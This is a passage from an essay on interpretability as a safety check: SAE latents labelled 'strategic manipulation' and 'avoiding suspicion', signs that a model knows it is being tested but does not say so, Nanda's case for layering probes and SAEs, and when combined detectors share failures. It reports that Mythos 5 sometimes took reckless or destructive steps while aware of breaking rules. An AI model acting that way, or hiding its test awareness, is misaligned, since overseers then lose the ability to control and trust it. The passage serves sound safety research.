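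Anthropic used SAEs more widely for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, notes on the model's system card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network, using a version of the model from partway through its final training. The researchers used gradients to estimate which latents affected the output, with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer counts among the card's main innovations the search for signs that the model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so.

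Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, makes a claim of presence about specific actions. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware of breaking rules while doing so. The actions were visible without an SAE, but the internal evidence bears on whether they were mistakes, and a wrong feature label could lead to the wrong remedy.

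Other methods can check such findings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes networks trained to translate an activation into a written explanation from which the activation can be rebuilt. These explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Neither percentage is reliable on its own unless we know how often the method is wrong. The gap between them is harder to dismiss, although benchmark problems differ from ordinary conversations in many other ways. Agreement between this method and SAE latents would be stronger evidence than agreement between two SAEs, because two SAEs can share the errors that their training objective encourages.

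None of these uses requires a complete dictionary or a small residual, as long as the conclusion is that something was present. A developer who cited the inactivity of the same latents as evidence that a model was safe would need both.

### One layer of defence

Nanda now argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability is itself unreliable, and he doesn't expect any current method to give high reliability for systems much more capable than people. He used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive system would find it harder to fake its internal states than its answers. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had come to strongly favour probes. He recommends combining imperfect methods, in which probes that need little compute run all the time and trigger checks that need more, while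 SAEs help investigate strange behaviour.

The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they fail on the same cases. If three detectors each miss 20% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 0.8% will get past all three. If they all fail on the same actions, the combination still misses 20%. A probe and an SAE that read the same layer may well share failures, since neither can detect what that layer doesn't contain. A behavioural test is more likely to fail on different cases.

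Some people who share Nanda's doubts don't think interpretability deserves this place. One commenter on the essay points out that besides catching a deceptive system, a developer may also have to convince others of the finding, or keep using a system already known to be untrustworthy, and that internal evidence doesn't obviously help much with either. Another replies that it could help with both. If a model's activations contained advanced bioengineering while it was writing a cake recipe, the developer would have a reason to stop it and evidence to show a sceptic. The sceptic would still want to see the bioengineering latent tested on ordinary recipes first.
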